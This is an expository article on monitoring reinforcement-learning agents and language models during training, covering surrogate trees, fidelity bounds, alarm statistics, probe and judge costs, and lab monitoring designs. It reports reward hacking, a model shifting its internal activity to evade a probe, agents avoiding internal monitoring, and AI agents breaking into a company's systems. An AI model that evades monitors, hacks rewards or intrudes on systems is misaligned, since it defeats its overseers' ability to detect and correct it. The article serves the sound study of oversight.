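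Over a whole training run, most of a language model's choices barely change. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at every position in solutions written by the trained model. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe, and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more cautious recipe.

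The few positions that changed accounted for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues had the untrained model write solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but substituted the trained model's choices at some of the positions where the two differed most. With SimpleRL, changing an average of 38 tokens per solution, or about 4%, raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to more than 25%, the trained model's level. In the opposite experiment, 29 tokens from the untrained model were enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to about 8%.

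A single alarm threshold therefore can't suit every agent. An Atari agent can change its preferred action in a large share of states without any effect on its score, and a language model can triple its accuracy while barely changing at 98% of positions. The second case is more worrying for monitoring, because a surrogate of the untrained model could match the trained model nearly everywhere and still miss what training had changed.

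Meng and colleagues also followed a seven-billion-parameter model through its checkpoints, using text from the final checkpoint as a fixed reference. The difference from the untrained model grew throughout training, and it grew fastest at the positions where it was already largest. The set of changed positions became more similar to the final set, slowly at first and then rapidly near the end. An engineer watching the run live couldn't have used this text, because the final checkpoint didn't exist yet.

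### Changes that come from the data or the fit

One altered decision can take an agent into a different part of its environment. Suppose an agent used to turn left at a fork in a building and now turns right. Its policy is the same in every other state, but it now spends all its time in the right-hand corridor. A tree fitted to its recent rollouts will describe that corridor and may share no branches with the previous tree. The turn at the fork is a real change and may be important, but the other differences between the trees only reflect where the agent now goes. Engineers can cause the same effect by introducing harder tasks or changing the starting positions.

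Comparing both policies on the same states avoids this confusion but can create another. Once an agent stops visiting a state, training no longer corrects its behaviour there, so its preferred action can drift without affecting any rollout. If the comparison includes such states, this drift will appear as a change.

The fit can also be unstable, particularly with decision trees. *Approximation Trees* (2018) explains that a small change in the data can lead the algorithm to choose a different first test, which then alters everything below it. The explanation may then depend more on the sample than on the model it is supposed to describe. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a tree can split on the height of either with nearly the same fidelity. If one tree used the ball and the next used the paddle, the agent would appear to have switched from one to the other, even though only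 the sample had changed.

*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) describes this problem in work that used small trees to keep a neural network readable during training. Repeated runs of CART, a standard algorithm for fitting trees, produced different trees, and many different trees could fit the same data equally well. Pruning the trees and fixing the random seed made the method much more reliable. However, a fixed seed can hide the problem from a monitor. The same data will always give the same tree, but slightly different data may still change which of two equally good tests CART chooses.

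More data usually makes refitted surrogates more consistent. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) compares ten trees extracted from a single model of diabetes risk. A method that generated extra examples for each branch produced substantially more similar trees than an older method. Engineers can do the same with an agent, because the policy can label every state they collect. Switching from trees to linear formulas does not reliably solve the problem. Mern and colleagues point out that LIME, which fits a linear formula around one decision, can give drastically different formulas after small variations in its training data.

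### What a difference between surrogates proves

Fidelity puts a limit on how much of a difference can come from poor fits. Let T₁ and T₂ be surrogates of the policies π₁ and π₂, and let D be the share of a fixed set of states on which two of these choose different actions. Wherever the surrogates disagree, at least one of three other disagreements must also occur: between T₁ and π₁, between π₁ and π₂, or between π₂ and T₂. Without any of these, all four would choose the same action. The surrogates' disagreement therefore can't exceed the other three added together:

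$$D(T_1, T_2) \le D(T_1, \pi_1) + D(\pi_1, \pi_2) + D(\pi_2, T_2)$$

The first and last terms on the right are the fitting errors, which are 1 minus each surrogate's fidelity, F₁ or F₂. Rearranging gives a minimum for the change in the policy:

$$D(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ge D(T_1, T_2) - (1 - F_1) - (1 - F_2)$$

If the surrogates have fidelities of 0.95 and 0.93 and differ on 0.30 of the states, the policy must have changed on at least 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.07 = 0.18 of the states and at most 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.42.

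This calculation shows that poor fits can't be the whole explanation, but the change could still be churn. For the R2D2 agents, a change on 18% of states would have been normal. The fidelities must also be measured on the same fixed states as the disagreement. If the second surrogate has a fidelity of 0.93 on its own policy's rollouts but only 0.80 on the fixed set, the minimum falls from 0.18 to 0.05.

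Identical surrogates don't prove that the policy stayed the same. With the same two fidelities, D(T₁, T₂) can be zero while the policies differ on as much as 12% of states. A hack confined to 3% of states fits within that margin. It would lower the fidelity of an unchanged surrogate by at most three percentage points, which an engineer could easily dismiss as noise. But experiments by Meng and colleagues show that changing a few percent of actions can be enough to transform the outcome.

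An engineer who has saved both policies can run them on the same states and count how often their actions differ. This measures the change more accurately than comparing any pair of surrogates because it avoids their fitting errors. The surrogates are then useful mainly for describing the change, for instance by showing that most of the new actions occur when the agent is near a bonus tile. If only the old surrogate and the new policy are available, as in cross-checkpoint agreement, the comparison has only one fitting error instead of two, so the estimate is more precise than one from two surrogates.

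### When fidelity drifts

Fidelity can change a great deal even after the agent has stopped learning. Shymanski and Sen (2026), in *SARL*, trained deep Q-networks to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid while an opponent placed obstacles in their way. The opponent used a decision tree with a maximum depth of 4 to predict the agent's next move. Some agents were rewarded for being easy or hard to predict, but the result relevant here is for agents rewarded only for reaching the goal.

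In the last 100 of 750 training episodes, the tree predicted 46.2% of the ordinary agents' moves. After training, Shymanski and Sen ran 1,000 test episodes and refitted the tree every ten episodes to the 500 most recent moves. The tree predicted 80.6% of moves in the last 100 test episodes. No training took place between the two measurements, so the increase doesn't mean that the policy became simpler.

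One likely cause is exploration. During training, the agents sometimes moved at random, which no tree can predict, while in the test they always took their preferred action. Exploration probably explains only part of the gap. If the tree predicted 80.6% of deliberate moves and a quarter of random ones, about 62% of all moves would have to be random to bring overall accuracy down to 46.2%. That seems high for the end of training, when the agents reached the goal in 98.8% of episodes.

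The trees also learned from different data. The training tree used experience accumulated over the run, which began with entirely random moves, while the test tree used only recent moves. The test opponent was also tougher. It tried to block the agent's predicted move at every step, and the agents' success rate fell to 18.0%. An agent stuck behind an obstacle may keep trying the same move, which would make it easier to predict.

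Shymanski and Sen acknowledge that they didn't test how the tree's accuracy would rise if it were refitted on the same schedule to a fixed or random policy. Without that baseline, we can't tell from their figures how much of the increase came from each cause. The figures do give engineers a reason to compare fidelities only when the exploration rate, environment and amount of data are the same.

### Whether complex policies are harder to imitate

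A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so it can't represent a policy that needs 100 separate rules. Fidelity can therefore fall as an agent learns more complicated behaviour, as it did at checkpoint C of the invented grid, where the agent had begun to take the number of remaining moves into account. But this doesn't always happen, and a steady decline in fidelity isn't necessarily a sign of progress or of a new strategy.

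A policy can be complicated for a network and simple for a tree, or the reverse, and whether the tree's fidelity falls depends on its inputs as much as on the policy. The local learning coefficient rose sharply when the mouse in the gridworld learned to go straight to the cheese. A tree can represent this policy with a few tests if its inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances to the cheese. It needs many more if its inputs are only the raw coordinates of the mouse and the cheese, because each test can use only one coordinate.

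Training can also make an agent easier to imitate. A skilled agent may follow the same few routes, so the surrogate has fewer kinds of situations to learn. In the warehouse task that Veronese and colleagues studied, the share of actions that matched the extracted rules rose during training. A drop in fidelity is a reason to look at some rollouts, but steady fidelity is not evidence that the policy has stayed the same.

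### What trees lose

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) converted trained networks into decision trees and compared their returns. They also tested their own method, SYMPOL, in which the agent is a decision tree from the start and learns directly from reward. The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

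| Task | Network | Tree of depth 5 | Tree of depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Moon landing | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |

The converted trees did well on mountain car and badly on the moon landing and the pendulum. Marton and colleagues summarised the losses with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. Across their tasks, the loss was 3.4 for trees of depth 5 and 2.5 for depth 8. The deeper trees averaged about 290 nodes, which is a lot to read.

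This is a problem for anyone following a run through its surrogates. A network could go from crashing to landing safely while every tree fitted to it still crashed. The trees might reflect some of the change in the agent's actions, but they wouldn't show that it had learned to land. Marton and colleagues measured returns, not how often the trees matched the networks' actions, so their results don't show how much fidelity the trees lost.

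SYMPOL requires no conversion, so an engineer can read the actual policy at any point in training. In one test, the agent had to cross a room to a goal while avoiding lava, and the goal and lava were always in the same places. It succeeded every time, but its tree never tested for the goal. The agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. They then retrained it with varied positions, and the new tree did test for the goal.

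This is good evidence that a readable policy can expose an unintended strategy, but it applies only to tasks that a tree can perform well. SYMPOL scored far below the network on the moon-landing task, and its average tree had about 50 nodes. Reading the real policy also doesn't eliminate churn. Marton and colleagues had to collect more data per update as training went on, partly because a change to one of the first tests can change how the whole tree routes its inputs.

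### Policies that act alike for different reasons

Even a surrogate that matched every action of the policy would not settle what those actions depend on. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy an expert taxi driver completing five jobs in a simulated town without running out of fuel. The networks had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. Gross and colleagues then checked whether any two policies behaved differently, using a program that follows every situation a policy can reach, including all random outcomes.

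Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically. Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect a policy's output. The rankings often differed. For example, some policies were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's position, while others were more sensitive to the position. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

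The hidden differences became visible when the task changed. The table shows the probability that each of five such policies would complete a longer series of jobs.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

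A surrogate fitted to the five-job task would be equally faithful to all five policies and couldn't predict which would fail at the sixth job. If an agent moved from one of these policies to another during training, neither its rollouts nor a refitted tree would show the change. It could still be a strategy shift, since the agent's actions would depend on different things.

The study also suggests caution about explanations that rank inputs by importance, because a new ranking at the next checkpoint may reflect an internal change that has no effect on behaviour in the current task. But Gross and colleagues compared separately trained networks, so their results don't show how often a single agent changes this way as it learns.

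The most direct way to expose such differences is to test the policy on altered tasks, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent in Pong. If two checkpoints behave alike in normal play but differently in the altered version, the agent has changed in a way that no surrogate fitted to normal play could show.

### Controls

Each innocent explanation predicts something an engineer can check. In the table, "same states" means a fixed set of states on which the engineer runs both policies directly.

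| Reason for the new surrogate | Several refits of one checkpoint | Old and new policies on the same states | Checkpoints further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy shift | Agree | Differ | Stay different or differ more |
| Policy churn | Agree | Differ, often where little is at stake | Differ by about the same amount |
| Different visited states | Agree | Agree almost everywhere | Agree almost everywhere |
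| Unstable fit | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

Real runs will often mix these patterns, so the size of each effect matters. To measure instability, the engineer can fit ten surrogates to one checkpoint, each with a different seed and a different sample of rollouts, and compare all 45 pairs on the fixed states. If no pair differs on more than 8% of the states, a 30% difference between two checkpoints is very unlikely to come from instability in the fit. Changing only the seed would underestimate the instability, because much of it comes from the sample.

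Refitting the surrogate to a frozen policy, on the usual schedule and with the same exploration rate, shows how much the surrogate and its fidelity change because of the data or the fit. Shymanski and Sen's experiment lacks this baseline. It can't measure churn, because a frozen policy has none, so the engineer also needs to compare checkpoints from a period when training continued but performance was flat. The strategy could still have shifted during that period.

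When the agent reaches new situations, adding a second set of reference states is better than replacing the first. The original set can then show whether the agent has changed its behaviour in familiar situations, and the second what it does in the new ones.

Finally, the engineer should measure fidelity separately in rare situations and in the highest-reward rollouts, where successful hacks are likely to be. Missing a hack that occurs in only a few states barely lowers a surrogate's average fidelity. If a surrogate matches the policy on 97% of all states but only 60% of those in the highest-reward rollouts, it is missing something about how the agent gets its reward, and the engineer should start by reading the rollouts where it fails.

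## What monitoring during training costs

Fitting ten surrogates to each checkpoint, keeping two sets of reference states and running a frozen policy for comparison takes far more work than fitting a single tree. For a small agent, the extra computation is minor, and most of the burden is the time people spend reading surrogates and investigating false alarms. For a large language model, the computation can be substantial too.

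### Collecting, fitting and storing

Training already produces rollouts, so getting them for monitoring takes almost no extra compute. The training software usually calculates the policy's action probabilities or values too, so most of the labels already exist. Relabelling old states or running the policy on a fixed reference set takes an extra pass through the network for each state, and the compute needed grows with the size of the policy. Collecting DAgger's extra states takes even longer if the surrogate has to act in a slow simulator or on a real robot.

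Fitting a small tree takes little computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the size of the policy. To fit a tree of depth 5 to 10,000 states with 20 inputs, an algorithm that sorts every input at every level needs roughly 13 million operations. Fifty updates to a network with 10,000 weights, each on a batch of 64 examples, take about 190 million. Refitting every 50 updates would therefore add about 7% to the computation for the updates, or 0.07% if the network had a million weights. These are rough counts, and no published study appears to have timed the refitting of a small surrogate during training. Searching for a formula can take more computation than training the network, so Dutta and colleagues fitted formulas only at intervals.

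A checkpoint in a common format takes up about two bytes per parameter. A control agent with 10,000 parameters needs 20 kilobytes, so an engineer can easily save thousands of copies. A language model with four billion parameters needs 8 gigabytes, and saving it at each of 400 steps would take 3.2 terabytes. For a model with 235 billion parameters, a single checkpoint is 470 gigabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer's running averages, which can make the checkpoint several times larger.

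Some training runs leave the model's original weights unchanged and train small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, so developers need to save only the adapters at each step. Yan and colleagues trained their Diplomacy model this way. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of the rank they used (32) contains one sixty-fourth as many numbers.

### Probes and judges

A linear probe needs about the least computation of any monitor for a language model. The model already computes its internal activations as it writes, and the probe only multiplies a few thousand of them by fixed weights. For a four-billion-parameter model, this adds less than a millionth to the computation for each token. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as separate language models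 with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with much less computation.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes two ways to use more computation on a probe. One is to prompt the model with a description of the monitoring task before applying the probe, which adds computation to every response. The other is to use the extra computation when building the monitor, which developers may have to repeat because a policy in training keeps changing. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a probe flagged, the model first exploited the probe's existing mistakes and later shifted its internal activity away from what the probe could detect. Refitting the probe would take newly labelled examples as well as computing time.

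Judges cost much more. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, and about six to train on it. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the four-billion-parameter policy takes 8 billion operations to write a token and 24 billion to train on it. Running the original model for comparison, which their training method requires, takes another 8 billion, for a total of 40 billion. Their main judge has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, so it needs 44 billion operations to read one. By this estimate, the judge roughly doubles the computation. If the policy were as large as the judge, the judge would add only about 20%. (The difference in time is probably smaller, because language models read faster than they write.)

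Developers can sometimes improve detection by spending more on computation. *Monitoring monitorability* found that a weak monitor oversees a strong agent better when it gets more computation for each case. But more computation doesn't always help, as Wong and colleagues found when they let their judges reason before judging.

### Reading the results

The two Diplomacy runs produced 6,400 rollouts of about 50,000 tokens each, or 320 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 17,000 hours to read them. Yan and colleagues did most of their analysis on 900 rollouts. They cut the text into overlapping pieces, so a 27-billion-parameter model had to process most of it twice before the sparse autoencoder could extract features. This took about two and a half times as many operations as generating the text. Three developers then had to rate 54 hypotheses.

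Investigating a serious incident costs far more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the help of other AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on computing to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. That is about 13 times what it cost to train the Diplomacy agents. Routine monitoring would not require such a detailed investigation, though a confirmed alarm might.

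Finding a hack also creates work for whoever has to fix the environment. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Where repairs are the bottleneck, a more sensitive monitor mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed hacks.

### How often to refit, and on how many rollouts

Suppose an engineer refits a surrogate every 50 updates and a transition between two strategies lasts 20 updates. If the transition is equally likely to start at any point between refits, the chance that a refit falls inside it is

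$$\frac{20}{50} = 40\%.$$

In the other 60% of cases, the surrogates describe the old strategy and the new one but nothing in between. The engineer still finds out about the shift, but on average 25 updates after it starts, when it is usually over. The engineer has to refit at least every 20 updates to be sure of one refit during the transition, and at least every 10 to be sure of two. Refitting every 10 updates requires five times as much fitting as the original schedule.

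Rare behaviour sets another limit. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}.$$

A behaviour that occurs in one of every 1,000 rollouts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 rollouts and a 95% chance in 3,000. But one example is rarely enough to change a surrogate. If a tree requires at least five examples to form a new branch, it takes about 9,150 rollouts to have a 95% chance of getting them. At 256 rollouts per step, as in Wong and colleagues' runs, collecting 3,000 takes 12 steps and collecting 9,150 takes 36. An engineer who can analyse only a tenth of the rollouts would need about 360 steps to analyse 9,150, which is most of a 400-step run.

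### False alarms over a long run

Testing for a shift at every refit produces false alarms even if each test is fairly strict. Suppose an engineer refits 300 times and raises an alarm whenever agreement with the old surrogate drops so far that chance alone would cause such a drop only 1% of the time. A run with no shift will cause three false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Reducing that probability to 5% requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 6,000 per test.

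A stricter threshold delays the warning of a gradual shift. If chance variation in the agreement has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 1% test requires a drop of about 4.7 points and the stricter test requires a drop of 7.2. A shift that lowers agreement by one point per refit would typically cross the first threshold at the fifth refit and the second at the eighth. With 50 updates between refits, the stricter test would give its warning 150 updates later. A sudden drop of 20 points would cross both thresholds at the same refit.

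The engineer could instead keep the 1% test and wait for two alarms in a row. Only about 3% of runs without a shift would produce such a pair, and the extra delay is a single refit. But the 3% figure assumes that the errors in neighbouring refits are independent, which they won't be if the refits share rollouts.

False flags are a bigger problem for monitors that check individual rollouts. Wong and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes and judges so that they mistakenly flagged 5% of honest answers in a validation set. At that rate, 256 honest rollouts per step would produce about 13 false flags per step, or 5,120 over 400 steps. Reading them at two minutes each would take a person about 170 hours. If 1 rollout in 1,000 were a hack and the monitor caught every one, only about one flag in 50 would be correct.

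Waiting until the number of flags rises is more practical. The table compares three rules for a 400-step run, again assuming that the monitor catches every hack and that its mistakes are independent. The last rule counts flags in separate blocks of ten steps, and its waits are measured from the start of a block.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per honest run | Average wait when 2% of rollouts are hacks | Average wait when 5% are hacks |
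|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flags in one step | 1.0 | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 29 flags in one step | 0.02 | 160 steps | 4 steps |
| 167 flags in ten steps | 0.02 | 13 steps | 10 steps |

Raising the threshold from 24 flags to 29 nearly eliminates false alarms. It hardly delays the detection of a common hack, but it greatly delays the detection of a rare one. Pooling ten steps removes most of that delay. An engineer could run both stricter rules together. The thresholds depend on the monitor's error rate staying at 5%, but that rate can drift as the policy's answers change.

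### Fitting live or afterwards

An engineer can also save the checkpoints and rollouts and fit the surrogates when training is over. With the same data and random seeds, this gives exactly the same history as live refitting. It also has practical advantages. The engineer can try different kinds of surrogate, ignore uneventful periods and fit more closely around a suspected shift. If a single lasting change occurred somewhere among 400 checkpoints, about nine comparisons are enough to find it, by repeatedly halving the range. (This shortcut can fail if the policy changes back, as in the coding runs that Wu and Tang studied.)

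An engineer can intervene during a run only if the models are refitted while it is in progress. Suppose a reward hack becomes the agent's main strategy at step 160 of 400 and the engineer stops the run at step 180. This saves 220 steps, or 55% of the run's cost. If monitoring adds 5% to the cost of each run, the savings cover it when at least 9% of runs go wrong in this way. If monitoring adds 20%, the threshold is 36%.

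For small experiments, stopping a run early probably saves too little compute to justify having someone monitor it. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 each on average, so stopping one at that point would save about 15 GPU-hours. It is probably better to fit the interpretable models after such runs end. A capable model with access to real tools is different, because the main reason to stop training is to prevent the damage the model could do before the run ends.

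### A staged design

A monitor doesn't have to apply its most expensive tools to everything. In a staged design, cheap measures run all the time, and an alarm triggers a more careful analysis. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per rollout and passes on a share f₁, and the next stage costs c₂ and passes on a share f₂ to a final stage that costs c₃, the average cost per rollout is

$$C = c_1 + f_1 c_2 + f_1 f_2 c_3.$$

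Suppose a probe that uses almost no compute flags 5% of rollouts. A judge reads the flagged rollouts, using as much compute on each as generating it took, and an investigating agent examines a tenth of those, using 20 times as much on each. The judge then adds 5% to the compute used to generate all the rollouts and the investigating agent adds 10%, for a total of 15%. Running the judge on every rollout would add 100% before any investigation.

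For a small control agent, the low-compute stage of monitoring can reuse the old surrogate. Checking whether a tree still predicts the agent's actions takes a few comparisons per state, so the check can run after every update, and a 20-update transition can no longer fall between two checks. When agreement drops, the engineer saves more checkpoints, compares the old and new policies directly, fits several new surrogates, and reads the rollouts where the old surrogate failed.

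Some tools are practical only at the later stages. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes a method that explains a language model's internal activity in words, generating hundreds of tokens for each activation. Explaining every token in one Diplomacy rollout would require generating at least ten million tokens.

A staged system can't catch hacks that its first stage misses, because the later stages never receive them. If the probe catches 68% of hacks, the whole system catches at most 68%, however good the judge is. Developers can reduce this risk by also sending the judge a random 1% of the rollouts. In a run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each, that is about 1,000 rollouts, which gives a 64% chance of including at least one instance of a hack that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts and that the probe always misses. If judging a rollout costs as much as generating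 it, this adds 1% to the cost of generation.

### What laboratories monitor

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol models. The monitoring is staged. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each training step took ten minutes, the run could continue for about six steps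 before the pause.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run the model, not to update its weights), though this varies widely between workloads. If generating rollouts took half of a run's compute, the overhead would be about 10% of the whole run. A judge as large as the policy would need about as much compute to read every rollout as the policy needed to write it, so the 20% presumably depends on most rollouts never reaching a compute-heavy stage. OpenAI doesn't give the share of its total compute that it monitors. The 20% also excludes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, during which OpenAI strengthened security and extended the monitoring.

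OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. By then, the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than Sol. None of these stages produces a readable imitation of the policy. They look for more dangerous behaviour than a coding model faking its tests, although OpenAI states separately that it monitors the written reasoning of its most advanced models for reward hacking.

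Coverage was much less complete a few months earlier. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the internal system for three weeks from 21 July, with access to its code and to the staff who ran it. They found that an agent could avoid monitoring in several ways and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. The second finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August post, which describes frontier reinforcement learning runs as an earlier focus of its monitoring. The two accounts may refer to different systems.

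Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published designs in which low-compute probes pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that both systems monitor for misuse by a model's users, and that neither deals with a policy that learns to evade its probes during reinforcement learning.
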